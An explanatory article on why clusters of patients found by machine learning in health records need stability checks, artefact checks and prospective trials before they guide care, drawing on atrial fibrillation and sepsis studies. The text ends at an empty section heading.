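# Why patient clusters found by machine learning need prospective trials before they guide care

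## Patient clusters and what using them in care assumes

A patient cluster is a set of patients whom an algorithm has grouped because their recorded data are similar. The method is unsupervised, meaning that the algorithm is not given an outcome or diagnosis to predict. The data usually come from electronic health records (EHRs), where hospitals keep diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and treatments. Once researchers name a cluster and propose it for use, it becomes a subphenotype, a subgroup within a disease or syndrome defined by a shared pattern of measurements.

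Clustering is most appealing when one diagnosis covers very different patients. Intensive care has many such diagnoses, including sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a sudden failure of inflamed lungs. A drug that helps some of these patients and harms others can look useless in a trial of all of them. Critical care researchers Gordon, Alipanah-Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue in their consensus report, *From ICU Syndromes to ICU Subphenotypes*, that this mixture has probably contributed to the failure of many treatments that had looked promising in the laboratory. By then, researchers had found four sepsis groups by clustering health records and two ARDS groups by analyzing trial data that included blood markers. Deciding whether doctors should treat those groups differently is much harder than finding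 them.

### From a hospital database to named groups

*Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders* (Salman, Javvadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole process to atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. The study used 13,967 patients from a public database of one Boston hospital's records, all admitted between 2014 and 2022 with one of six diagnosis codes. This sample limits what the clusters can describe. It leaves out people whose doctors manage the condition entirely in clinic, because the database holds no outpatient visits, and 59% of the patients in it had spent time in intensive care.

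The team then cut 42 candidate variables to 35, dropping those that had no recorded values or depended on a separate archive. The remaining variables covered age and sex, other illnesses, drugs, laboratory results, the rhythm disorder itself and hospital use. The team counted an illness as present if its code appeared anywhere in a patient's record, and used the median of each patient's laboratory values over all visits.

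Patient records have gaps, and most clustering algorithms need a value for every measurement. Salman and colleagues had no albumin result for one patient in five (albumin is the main protein in blood plasma), so they estimated it from the five most similar patients. Another option is to discard incomplete cases. Altememi, Favaloro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unsupervised Global CBC/RUO/CPD Phenotyping Identifies Haematological Clusters Enriched for Thrombocytopenia Severity*, which started with 254,289 blood specimens from a Sydney hospital. They used 41 measurements per specimen and kept 241,591 specimens. Requiring all 173 available measurements would have left them with none.

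The analyst puts the variables on one scale by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, called standardising, the result depends on the units. For example, a creatinine of 4 mg/dL instead of 1 means that the kidneys are failing, but in raw numbers this difference is smaller than the one between platelet counts of 200 and 210, which is clinically unimportant.

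Many teams also compress the variables before clustering. Salman and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that reduces the 35 variables to ten numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the originals. They then ran the k-means clustering algorithm on those ten numbers.

### How k-means forms groups

k-means treats each patient as a point in space. With *d* variables, patient *i* becomes a list of *d* numbers, $x_i$, and two patients are alike when the straight-line distance between their points is short. The analyst fixes the number of groups, *k*, in advance. The aim, as Vilsmeier, Eibensteiner and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies*, explain, is to give each of the *n* patients a group so as to minimise the total

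$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-m_{c(i)}\rVert^2,\qquad m_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,c(i)=j}x_i .$$

Here $c(i)$ is the group that holds patient *i*, $m_j$ is the centroid of group *j* (the average position of its members), and $n_j$ is the number of members. The goal is to make the total squared distance between patients and their own group's centroid as small as possible. There are too many possible divisions to check them all, so the standard algorithm starts from *k* provisional centroids and alternates two steps.

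1. **Assign.** Put each patient in the group whose centroid is nearest, the *j* with the smallest $\lVert x_i-m_j\rVert^2$.
2. **Update.** Move each centroid to the average of the patients now in its group.

Neither step can raise the total, so the process settles. Unlucky starting centroids can produce a poor division, so analysts repeat the process from many starting points and keep the division with the lowest total. Altememi and colleagues used 50 starting points. To place a new patient afterwards, analysts run only the assignment step and leave the centroids fixed. A fixed formula like this, which uses data available when the decision is made, is called an assignment rule. It gives every patient a group, including one who lies almost midway between two centroids.

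k-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, and the data seldom settle how many that should be. Salman and colleagues tried two to eight groups and scored the results on four standard indices. One favoured four groups, another six, another seven and another eight. They chose six because that solution was the most reproducible on repeated subsamples, left enough deaths in each group to analyse, and made clinical sense. Kistkins, Luganceva and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct insulin sensitivity profiles revealed by clustering based on continuous glucose monitoring*, had 75 people with type 1 diabetes to divide. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer patients lie to their own group than to the next one, pointed to 11 groups. The team settled on six, partly because six were easier to interpret, and the smallest held five people.

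The last step is naming the clusters. Salman and colleagues based their names on the variables for which a group's average was more than half a standard deviation from that of the whole cohort. They chose labels such as "Renal Dysfunction" and "Warfarin-Predominant Anticoagulation". The second label describes a drug that doctors had prescribed, which shows how readily a cluster can reflect past care instead of disease. They call the labels shorthand, but a name on a screen will sound like a diagnosis to most clinicians. *Phenotype clustering in health care* (2022), a review for clinicians, also warns that every clustering method can produce groups where no natural groups exist.

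### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis, the other method that recurs in this field, uses a probability model instead of distances. It assumes that each patient belongs to one of *k* hidden classes, that a share $\pi_j$ of patients belongs to class *j*, and that each class has its own typical frequencies of findings. Within a class, the basic model treats the findings as independent of one another. Fitting the model estimates the shares and frequencies, and Bayes' theorem then gives each patient a probability of belonging to each class, in proportion to $\pi_j\prod_{\ell}p_{j\ell}(x_{i\ell})$, where $p_{j\ell}(x_{i\ell})$ is the chance in class *j* of the patient's result on variable $\ell$. Suppose that 70% of patients belong to class A, where 10% have kidney failure and 20% have low albumin, and 30% belong to class B, where the figures are 60% and 50%. A patient with both findings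 scores 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014 for A and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09 for B, so the probability of class B is 0.09 / 0.104, or about 87%. k-means would assign the patient to a group without giving a probability. Because latent class analysis assumes independence within classes, it may need a spurious extra class when two findings occur together for a reason that the classes do not capture. Critical care researchers apply the same approach to continuous measurements, and latent class analysis of clinical data and blood markers produced the two ARDS groups.

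### What decision support would do with a cluster

Clinical decision support is software that gives information or advice about a particular patient to a clinician making a decision. At a minimum, it could display the patient's cluster label. It could also prompt a test. In the blood study by Altememi and colleagues, specialists reviewed the notes behind 225 specimens with low platelet counts. In one cluster, 49 of the 68 reviewed specimens came from patients whose bone marrow was making too few platelets. If a laboratory suggested a marrow examination whenever a specimen fell in that cluster, the suggestion would rest on a wrong or incomplete mechanism for 19 patients in 68, based on those figures.

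The most consequential use is to recommend or withhold a treatment. For example, software could advise doctors to move patients in the warfarin cluster to a newer anticoagulant. Salman and colleagues raise the idea of a review guided by the cluster, but point out that their data cannot identify the patients with mechanical heart valves or other good reasons to stay on warfarin. Displaying a label without a recommendation is somewhat safer, but it can still change treatment, because a doctor who sees a high-risk label may send the patient to intensive care or start a stronger drug.

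### Five claims, and the studies that can test them

A hospital that lets a cluster steer care is relying on five separate claims, and no single kind of study can test them all.

A *retrospective study* analyses existing data, usually recorded by staff during ordinary care. The researchers enrol nobody and assign no treatment. In a *prospective observational study*, researchers decide beforehand whom to include and what to measure, then follow patients without altering their care. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign treatments at random, so the groups differ systematically only in treatment. A *guided-care trial* is a randomised trial in which researchers randomly assign patients or whole hospitals to either care guided by patients' clusters or usual care.

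| Claim | Study that can test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The groups recur in new samples and other hospitals | Retrospective study, repeating the clustering on other patients | Whether staff can identify the groups at the bedside |
| Staff can place a new patient correctly, in time to act | Prospective observational study, with the assignment rule running on live data | Whether the placement matters to the patient |
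| The groups differ in outlook under the same care | Retrospective or, better, prospective observational study | Whether any treatment should change |
| The groups differ in their response to a treatment | Randomised trial of that treatment, analysed by cluster; a finished trial can serve | Whether using the clusters does any good |
| Care guided by the clusters improves outcomes | Guided-care trial | Whether the benefit holds in other hospitals and lasts |

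The evidence gives little support for reading success on one row as partial success on the next. In *Phenotyping of AMI patients using machine learning* (2026), a study of heart attack patients, 2.5% of one cluster and 24.3% of the other died within a year. But when the researchers repeated the clustering on random subsamples of 80% of the patients, the median adjusted Rand index was 0.19. This index measures how far two groupings of the same patients agree, with 1 for identical groupings and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Both results can hold if patients run along a continuum from fairly well to very ill, because a cut almost anywhere will then separate low mortality from high, and the cut can move a long way between samples. The paper presents the mortality gap as the core evidence that its clusters are clinically relevant, but the gap cannot make up for unstable membership if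 a doctor has to act on a particular patient's cluster.

Doctors also could not have computed the clusters in the atrial fibrillation study on the day a patient was first admitted, because 33 of the 35 variables summarise the patient's whole record, including later admissions.

Clusters that differ in outlook also need to be compared with the information clinicians already have. Salman and colleagues measured how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will die sooner, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. A model using age, sex, a standard stroke-risk score, three laboratory values and the clusters scored 0.733. Replacing the clusters with three facts about hospital use (number of visits, any intensive care stay and total days in hospital) raised the score to 0.745.

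Most proposals fall short in moving from predicting patients' outlook to choosing their treatment. Statisticians call a cluster prognostic if its members have a different outlook under the same care, and predictive if they gain more or less than others from a given treatment. A drug that works well in a milder group may not help a group with high mortality. Gordon and colleagues argue that subphenotypes must separate patients by response to treatment if they are to affect care, and report that dividing sepsis patients by severity or by failing organ has generally not led to successful treatments. Ordinary records are weak evidence of differences in response, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that are also related to survival. In the atrial fibrillation data, 55% of the cluster with the fewest other illnesses had no recorded oral anticoagulant, against 8% of the warfarin cluster,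 a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Salman and colleagues name two designs that could test whether clusters respond differently, a prospective cohort in which all patients follow one treatment protocol or a fresh analysis of a finished randomised trial. The trial is much stronger, since a cohort with no randomised comparison group cannot easily distinguish a good response from a good outlook.

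Even when clusters do differ in their response to a treatment, using them to guide care may not improve outcomes. The cluster label may arrive after the drug has been given, the rule may put patients near a boundary in the wrong cluster, and clinicians may ignore the advice or may already have been choosing well without it. Only a trial that compares cluster-guided care with usual care measures the combined effect of all these problems.

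### How few clusters reach practice

Two reviews from 2026 conclude that clusters are rarely used in care. *Capturing clinical heterogeneity* (Long, 2026) finds that, despite a growing body of research, clustering has had limited use in routine clinical work compared with supervised models, which learn to predict a known outcome. Long suggests this is because there is no definitive outcome against which to check a clustering, results change with the method, and clinicians find them hard to interpret. Health records add another problem, because the way hospitals collect data can itself shape the groups. *Good things come in threes* (Lisik, De Kok and colleagues, 2026) also finds practical implementation lacking, and attributes this to weak methods, thin reporting and too little attention to clinical context. Both reviews propose frameworks for addressing these problems.

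In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Lunde found registered prospective trials for 34 of them, and evaluations on outcomes such as death or readmission for three. These figures cover AI of all kinds, so they are limited evidence about clusters in particular, but they suggest that regulatory clearance alone would not close the gap in prospective testing.

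Researchers who build clusters often say that theirs are not ready to guide care. Salman and colleagues describe their six groups as "not a basis for allocating treatment". Altememi and colleagues write that nobody should use membership of their blood clusters to guide clinical decisions without further validation. By contrast, *A reproducible symptom-based computational phenotyping framework for longitudinal fibromyalgia analysis* (2026) presents clusters of people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, as suitable for use in routine clinical workflows, on the grounds that fixed centroids carry over unchanged to new patients and a standard hospital computer can do the calculations in near real time. Fixed centroids and fast calculation help clinicians assign a patient to a cluster in time, but they don't show whether patients in different clusters need different care.

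## Checking that the clusters are stable and not made by the records

Fixed centroids will place any new patient in a cluster, but k-means would have produced centroids even if the original patients had formed no groups. If 100 patients have a laboratory value that follows a single bell-shaped curve and an analyst requests two groups, k-means cuts the curve near the middle. The cut alone makes the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of methods for finding subgroups, warns that such gaps can look large in any clustering of a homogeneous population. Nobody can spot an artificial split by inspecting 35 variables, so analysts need tests that give a poor result when there are no groups.

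### Comparison with data that have no groups

The silhouette score is the most common check, and it is a weak one. For patient *i*, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other members of the patient's own cluster, and $b_i$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The patient's score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all patients. A value near 1 means compact clusters that lie far apart. A value near 0 means that a typical patient is about as close to the next cluster as to their own. Because the calculation needs at least two clusters, it can never favour the answer that there is only one group. It also does not measure whether another sample of patients would produce the same clusters.

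In *Phenotyping cardiogenic shock*, Elmahrouk, Daoulah and colleagues (2026) studied 1,513 patients whose hearts were pumping too little blood to keep their organs working. They used data from a registry in the Gulf states and clustered the patients on seven variables from admission, including age, blood pressure, lactate and creatinine. Two clusters scored 0.1355 and four scored 0.1195. The team chose four, partly because a plot of the spread within clusters levelled off there, but mainly because four groups seemed more useful to clinicians and matched the usual practice in shock registries.

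That is a reasonable way to choose a description, but it is poor evidence that there are four kinds of cardiogenic shock. Elmahrouk and colleagues acknowledge that the choice was subjective. They point to hospital mortality as evidence, which ranged from 22.4% in one cluster to 78.4% in another, but a continuum of severity could produce that gap, as with the heart attack clusters. They still suggest that doctors might treat the lowest-risk cluster more conservatively and start mechanical circulatory support earlier in another.

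A silhouette score as low as 0.12 is hard to interpret without a comparison. In ATLAS-AF, a study of atrial fibrillation clusters, Salman and colleagues shuffled each variable separately among the patients, so that one patient's creatinine ended up beside another's age and a third's drug history. This kept each variable's distribution but removed the relationships between variables. They then ran the same pipeline on the shuffled data, which had a silhouette score of 0.1185, compared with 0.1386 for the real data. The Gulf study used different variables and a different distance measure, so its score cannot be compared directly with these, but the ATLAS-AF results show how close a score in this range can be to that of data with no structure. The gap statistic, which supported seven groups in ATLAS-AF, makes a similar comparison between the spread within clusters and the spread in artificial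 data without clusters.

Comparing the clusters with those found in shuffled data is a weak test, because shuffling also removes ordinary correlations, such as the one between kidney disease and anaemia. Data from patients who vary smoothly from fairly well to very ill would pass this test even though the patients don't form separate groups. A harder test uses artificial patients drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same correlations as the real data. If the real clusters are no better separated than the artificial ones, the algorithm has probably divided a continuous range of patients into groups.

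### Refitting on resampled patients

Another test is to cluster a random subset of the patients and see whether the same people end up together. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 4 in the next. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) gets round this by counting pairs of patients. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of patients in group *i* of the first grouping and group *j* of the second, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those groups, and let *n* be the number of patients. Among *m* patients there are $\binom{m}{2}=m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Then

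$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}},$$

where $S=\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}$ counts the pairs that are together in both groupings, $A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}$ counts those together in the first, and $B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}$ those together in the second. *E* is the value of *S* that chance would give on average.

Suppose one run divides six patients into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and a second run divides them into {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}. Only patients 3 and 4 have changed places, so four of the six have kept their group, which sounds like fair agreement. Each grouping contains six pairs, so *A* = *B* = 6. Only two pairs, 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, are together both times, so *S* = 2. There are 15 possible pairs, which makes *E* = 36/15 = 2.4, and

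$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{2-2.4}{6-2.4}\approx-0.11.$$

The agreement is slightly worse than chance. Two even splits of six patients always agree on at least four of them once the analyst has matched up the labels. Of the ten ways to split six patients into two groups of three, one is identical to the first run, with an ARI of 1, and the other nine each have an ARI of −0.11, so the average is exactly zero. The percentage of patients who "stayed in their cluster" can therefore make useless clusters look fairly stable.

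Salman and colleagues drew 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the patients, and repeated the clustering in two ways. The first kept the trained neural network and repeated only k-means, while the second also retrained the network from scratch. They then repeated the full process 50 times on the shuffled data. Besides the ARI, they measured how much each original cluster overlapped with its closest match after refitting. They calculated this overlap as the number of patients in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them.

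| What the team repeated | ARI with the clusters from all patients | Average overlap per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| k-means only | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Network training and k-means | 0.406 | 0.516 |
| Network training and k-means, on shuffled data | 0.199 | 0.378 |

The second row is the fairer test of stability, because the network is part of the method that produced the clusters. The first row alone would make them look very stable. Most of the instability seems to come from the network. When the team retrained it on all the same patients, changing only its random starting values, the ARI was 0.400.

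The third row shows why 0.406 should not be judged against zero. An ARI of zero is the agreement expected if patients were grouped at random, but the same algorithm run on the same variables tends to divide patients in similar places even when there are no real clusters. Two of the six clusters were barely more stable than those found in shuffled data. Overlap was 0.435 for the warfarin cluster and 0.446 for the renal cluster, compared with an average of 0.378 after shuffling, and both 95% intervals extended well below that average. Refitting also mixed these two clusters together more often than any other pair.

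Differences in mortality between clusters were much more stable than cluster membership. In all 100 full refits, the clusters with the highest and lowest proportions of recorded deaths were at least 18.8 percentage points apart, while the gap in shuffled data never exceeded 4.4 points. But the six clusters ranked in the same order of mortality in only 16% of refits, and the same cluster had the highest mortality in 36%. The data clearly contain information about who is likely to die, but they don't determine a single way to group the patients.

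Consensus clustering uses the same refits to calculate, for every two patients, the share of runs that put them in the same cluster. The analyst can then form final clusters from these shares. A share near 1 or 0 means that the runs mostly agree on whether the two patients belong together. In ATLAS-AF, 4.0% of pairs had a share between 0.1 and 0.9 when only k-means changed, and 35.2% did when the network also changed. This disagreement is hard to see in a single chart of the six clusters.

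Analysts should also vary the number of groups and track how patients are regrouped. In ATLAS-AF, the silhouette score changed by only 0.017 between four and eight groups. With the network fixed, the ARI was between 0.889 and 0.955 for every number tried, so reproducibility gave only a slight reason to prefer six. But the choice mattered a great deal for some patients. The six-group version had a renal cluster in which 48.1% of patients had died, while the four-group version merged that cluster into a mixed group of 3,906 patients, of whom 35.1% had died.

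### Scoring each patient with ERICA

The ARI gives one number for a whole grouping. Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026), in *ERICA*, propose a five-step method that also shows which clusters and patients are unstable.

1. Cluster all the patients to obtain reference clusters.
2. Cluster a random 80% of them, and match each new cluster to the reference cluster with the nearest centroid.
3. Assign the remaining 20% to the new clusters and record where each patient goes.
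4. Repeat the second and third steps, 200 times in the paper's experiments.
5. For each patient, find the cluster they entered most often and the share of their assignments that went there.

If a patient was in the held-out fifth 40 times and entered cluster A in 30 of them, the patient's share is 0.75. A cluster's score is the average share of the patients who entered it more often than any other cluster, and the ERICA statistic is the average of the cluster scores. It is 1 if each patient always enters the same cluster, and falls to its minimum of $1/K$ if patients scatter evenly over *K* clusters (0.25 for four clusters). The ATLAS-AF result on shuffled data suggests that $1/K$ is too lenient a baseline in practice, and that analysts should also run ERICA on structureless data.

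Sorooshyari and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with four overlapping groups. With 10,000 cases, k-means recovered four groups in every setting, with replicability scores above 0.94. With 100 cases, 1,000 variables and a lot of noise, the procedure selected two groups, missing half of them, but still had a replicability score of 0.992. This illustrates their point that replicability is necessary but not sufficient.

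They then turned to three sets of gene measurements from breast tumours, a field in which influential studies had used clustering to establish four subtypes. In one set of 344 tumours, k-means with four clusters gave cluster scores of only 0.385 to 0.493. Across the three datasets, two choices of genes and three clustering methods, the procedure selected between two and eight groups, but never four. This shows that the number of groups can depend heavily on the genes and the algorithm, even in a field where a particular number has become standard. It doesn't refute the four subtypes, because the rule for choosing the number deliberately favours more groups and the team tried few settings.

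### Clusters that come from the records

A cluster can pass all these tests and still be an artefact of how hospitals keep records, because recording habits are stable too. Health records describe what staff did as well as what was wrong with the patient. A doctor who does not suspect liver disease may not order a bilirubin test, so the missing result carries information about both the patient and the doctor. *Phenotype clustering in health care* gives this example and reports no consensus on how to handle such gaps. Filling them with the median, as the Gulf team did, makes an untested patient look average. Adding a variable for missing results preserves the information, but the algorithm may then group patients by which tests their doctors ordered.

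Parsons, Barlow and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling scalable clinical interpretation of ML-based phenotypes using real world data*, used health records from two English hospital trusts to cluster patients with heart failure or stroke. To find out what separated the clusters, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the variables, to predict each patient's cluster. In one heart failure analysis, the clusters turned out to separate patients by whether a blood sodium result was on record. Hospitals routinely measure sodium in everyone with heart failure, so the team concluded that the data were biased.

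They also found a heart failure cluster whose members had no blood tests during the period studied. Many of these patients seemed to have come in for a day procedure such as a heart scan, and were very unlikely to have acute heart failure. The algorithm had found a real difference, but the difference came from a mistake in selecting patients. The team removed these patients and ran the clustering again.

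Combining several algorithms does little to prevent clusters that reflect how records were made, because the algorithms all use the same records. Parsons and colleagues built some of their groupings by combining different methods, and in one of these a cluster still stood out for having fewer recorded sodium tests. They also warn that an algorithm may separate patients by year of admission when practice changes, as it did when hospitals replaced a heart failure blood test called BNP with NT-proBNP. In the stroke data, some clusters depended on procedure codes with no clinical meaning, such as one for a scan of a single body area. Testing and coding practices differ between hospitals, which is one reason clusters found at one hospital may not carry over to another.

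Diagnosis codes accumulate with every admission, so patients who came to hospital more often looked sicker in ATLAS-AF, which used codes from the whole record. Salman and colleagues measured this effect by recalculating the variables using only the first admission for atrial fibrillation. Counting the whole record had raised the recorded prevalence of illnesses and drug use by an average of 9.8 percentage points among patients with several admissions, and had made no difference among those with only one.

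Clustering on the first-admission data gave an ARI of about 0.15 with the original clusters. Part of that fall came from losing seven variables that the team could not calculate for a single admission, and part from the change in counting. The warfarin cluster had the lowest overlap, at 0.141. Its share of patients had also fallen from 19.6% in 2014–2016 to 10.9% in 2020–2022, as doctors moved to newer drugs. The team calls this cluster largely an artefact of how the study recorded treatment.

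Another cluster, whose name "High AF Chronicity" suggests long-standing disease, was defined mainly by the time between a patient's first and last admissions with an atrial fibrillation code. That time is zero for the half of the cohort admitted only once. When the team removed this variable and others that counted hospital use, the cluster disappeared and one marked by obesity and sleep apnoea replaced it.

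Removing suspect variables and clustering again is a useful check, but the result should be compared with that of refitting with nothing removed. When Salman and colleagues took out only total days in hospital, number of visits and any intensive care stay, the ARI with the original clusters was 0.438, which on its own would suggest a large change. But refitting with all the variables gave about 0.40 to 0.43, so these three had done little to decide which patients were grouped together. They had still inflated some of the differences between clusters. Without them, the gap between the clusters with the most and the least use of intensive care narrowed from 44.2 percentage points to 25.1.

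Records can distort the outcomes as well. Because the team had no data on clinic visits, it stopped following surviving patients at their last discharge. Median follow-up was 5.3 days in the cluster with the fewest other illnesses, against 855 days in the chronicity cluster. Only 11.1% of patients in the cluster with the fewest other illnesses had a recorded death, the lowest figure of the six clusters. But so many of them left observation early that the data are compatible with a one-year mortality anywhere from 10.2% to 94.4%, which is too wide a range to show that the cluster is low-risk.

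### Why p-values between clusters mislead

Papers on clusters usually include a table that compares the groups on every variable, with small p-values. In the Gulf study, all seven clustering variables differed between the clusters at p < 0.001. The algorithm had formed the clusters to differ on those variables, so the p-values add almost no information. In the opening example of 100 patients with no groups, an ordinary t-test between the two halves would give a *t* statistic of about 13 and a p-value far below 0.001.

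Statisticians call it double dipping when researchers use the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulates its effect on confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. An ordinary 90% interval should contain the true difference 90% of the time. In the simulations, it did so close to 90% of the time when the groups were well separated, but only 37% of the time when the data had no real groups. So the usual statistics are least reliable when the clusters are doubtful.

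Testing clusters on held-back patients does not prevent false positives. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated data with no groups, clustered one part and assigned the remaining cases to those clusters. Tests on the remaining cases alone still produced false positives. If a rule assigns patients with high creatinine to cluster B, then the new patients in cluster B will have high creatinine, whether or not B is a natural group.

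Their solution, selective inference, changes the comparison behind the p-value. An ordinary test calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the two groups had the same true average. The selective test considers only those datasets in which the algorithm would have produced these same two clusters:

$$p=P\left(D\ge d\;\middle|\;\text{the algorithm returns these two clusters}\right).$$

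Here *d* is the observed distance between the cluster averages, and *D* is the distance in a new dataset where the true averages are equal. To make the calculation feasible, Gao and colleagues hold the rest of the data fixed, move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their averages, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. In one of their examples, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore measures how unusual a distance of 4 is among distances of at least 2.8, instead of among all distances. A difference that looked extraordinary may be common among clusters that this algorithm would find.

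The correction's extra conditions make real differences harder to detect, and its basic version assumes independent, bell-shaped measurements with equal variance, which hospital data seldom satisfy. Newer methods address some of these problems. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) handles variables whose variances and correlations are unknown, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering to make real differences easier to detect. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) covers k-means on the output of certain neural networks, which is close to what ATLAS-AF did.

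In most clustering studies, researchers also decide which variables to keep and how many groups to report. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) presents a corrected test for sequences of such steps. On customer data, the ordinary test found a difference in spending on sweets between two clusters, but the corrected test did not. However, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* cautions that an exact test for k-means or hierarchical clustering does not automatically cover a pipeline in which the analyst adapts many steps to the data.

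A selective p-value tests whether the true averages of two clusters differ. They would differ even if an algorithm had cut a continuum of severity in half, so a valid selective p-value does not establish that patients fall into distinct types. For most clinical papers, it is sensible to describe the clustering variables without p-values and test only variables that the algorithm never used. The algorithm in the Gulf study did not use death in hospital, so the difference in mortality does not come from double dipping, but it may reflect little more than the known link between lactate and death.

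### Four conditions for clinical use

Salman and colleagues set four conditions that their clusters must meet before they can influence care. Assignment must be reproducible for an individual patient and must use data available when the doctor makes the decision. The cluster must add information the clinician does not already have. The last condition, which they consider decisive, is that the clusters must be predictive as well as prognostic.

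They judge that the clusters fail the first two conditions. On the third, they argue only that six named groups are easier to interpret than a regression model that predicts death slightly better. Their study contains no evidence on the fourth.

For the first condition, they recommend publishing a fixed network and fixed centroids, so that the same record always gets the same label. That would remove the variation between refits, and any hospital software would need it. But the data don't determine which clusters to fix, because another training run on the same patients would have produced noticeably different clusters, and the team could have fixed those instead.

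## Testing the clusters in other hospitals

Fixing the centroids determines which label a patient gets, but the label may not mean the same thing at another hospital. Researchers have examined this most closely for four sepsis groups from the SENECA (Sepsis Endotyping in Emergency Care) study, which clustered health records from Pennsylvania. Other teams have since applied the groups to patients in Boston, the Netherlands, Sweden, England and Norway.

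### Two ways to test a clustering on new patients

*Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2021) distinguishes two tests. In result-based validation, researchers keep the original clusters and assign new patients to them. With k-means, for example, each new patient is assigned to the cluster with the nearest original centroid. In method-based validation, researchers rerun the whole method on the new patients, with the same algorithm and number of clusters, and check whether similar clusters appear.

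The two tests can give different results. Suppose that patients differ only in a severity score, and that scores at hospital A are spread evenly from 0 to 8. If an analyst asks for two groups, k-means puts the centroids at 2 and 6, with the boundary at 4. Hospital B admits sicker patients, with scores spread evenly from 3 to 11. Hospital A's centroids place seven in eight of hospital B's patients in the severe group. Rerunning k-means at hospital B moves the boundary to 7 and gives two equal groups. Each hospital now has a mild group and a severe group with different mortality, but three in eight of hospital B's patients are severe according to the old centroids and mild according to the new ones.

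If the patients had formed two separate clumps, around 2 and 9, hospital B's sicker intake would have changed the sizes of the clumps but left the boundary in the gap between them. So it is worth checking whether the two tests agree. Ullmann and colleagues describe a method in which researchers give each new patient one label from the original clusters and another from the new clustering, then measure how well the labels match.

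If the original centroids work in a new hospital, the rule still separates patients by something it did not use, such as survival. Even an arbitrary cut through a continuum can pass this test. If the test fails, a label has a different meaning in the new hospital, or hardly anyone there receives it. Rerunning the method and finding the same groups is better evidence that they exist outside the original data. If the groups do not reappear, the result is harder to interpret, because the patients may form no natural groups, the algorithm may be unstable, or the hospitals may differ in whom they admit and what they measure. K-means may also miss a group that is rare in the new hospital and split a large one instead.

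Readers of clustering papers should also check what "external validation" means. Statisticians often use the term for comparing clusters with a variable the algorithm did not use, which a team can do without patients from a second hospital.

### How SENECA derived its four groups

In *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) began with 1.3 million visits to 12 hospitals in one health system between 2010 and 2012. They kept 20,189 visits, by about 16,600 people, in which the patient had a suspected infection and signs of organ failure within six hours of arrival. For each visit they recorded 29 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs and blood tests, and took the most abnormal value from those six hours.

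More than 20% of these values were missing for 21 of the 29 variables, and more than half were missing for 12 of them, according to *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues, 2026), a later repeat of the study in Europe. The SENECA team estimated the missing values from each patient's other data, then ran consensus clustering with k-means. Four groups fitted best, and latent class analysis also supported four.

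| Group | Share of visits | Typical features | 28-day mortality, 2010–2012 | 28-day mortality, 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal results | 5% | 9% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, poor kidney function | 13% | 11% |
| γ | 27% | Inflammation, poor lung function | 24% | 9% |
| δ | 13% | Shock, high lactate, liver damage | 40% | 29% |

The last column comes from the team's main replication, a rerun of the clustering on 43,086 visits from 2013 and 2014. Four groups again fitted best, with similar sizes and average characteristics, and Seymour and colleagues concluded that the groups were reproducible. But the visits were to the same 12 hospitals, so the replication tested the clustering in a later period, not in another health system.

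The mortality figures also fit poorly with that conclusion. Mortality in the γ group fell from 24% in the first period, the second-highest of any group, to 9% in the second, tied for the lowest. Overall mortality fell only from about 17% to 12%, which is not enough to explain the γ group's drop. The later γ group probably contained a different mix of patients, even though its averages were similar.

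The team also applied the original centroids to 583 patients with sepsis from pneumonia and to 4,737 participants in three trials, and used the trial results to simulate treatment effects. All four groups appeared, with much the same clinical features as before. This similarity is largely a product of the method, which assigns patients to groups by those same features.

Blood markers that the algorithm had not used are better evidence. The median level of interleukin-6, a protein that rises with inflammation, was 3.0 to 8.3 times as high in δ as in α across these four sets of patients. The labels therefore carry some biological information beyond the 29 variables, although severity could account for much of it. The average organ failure score rose in the same order as mortality in the first period, from 3.0 in α to 6.6 in δ. Seymour and colleagues argue that the groups differ in more than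 severity, because each contained patients with a wide range of scores.

### The SENECA centroids in intensive care

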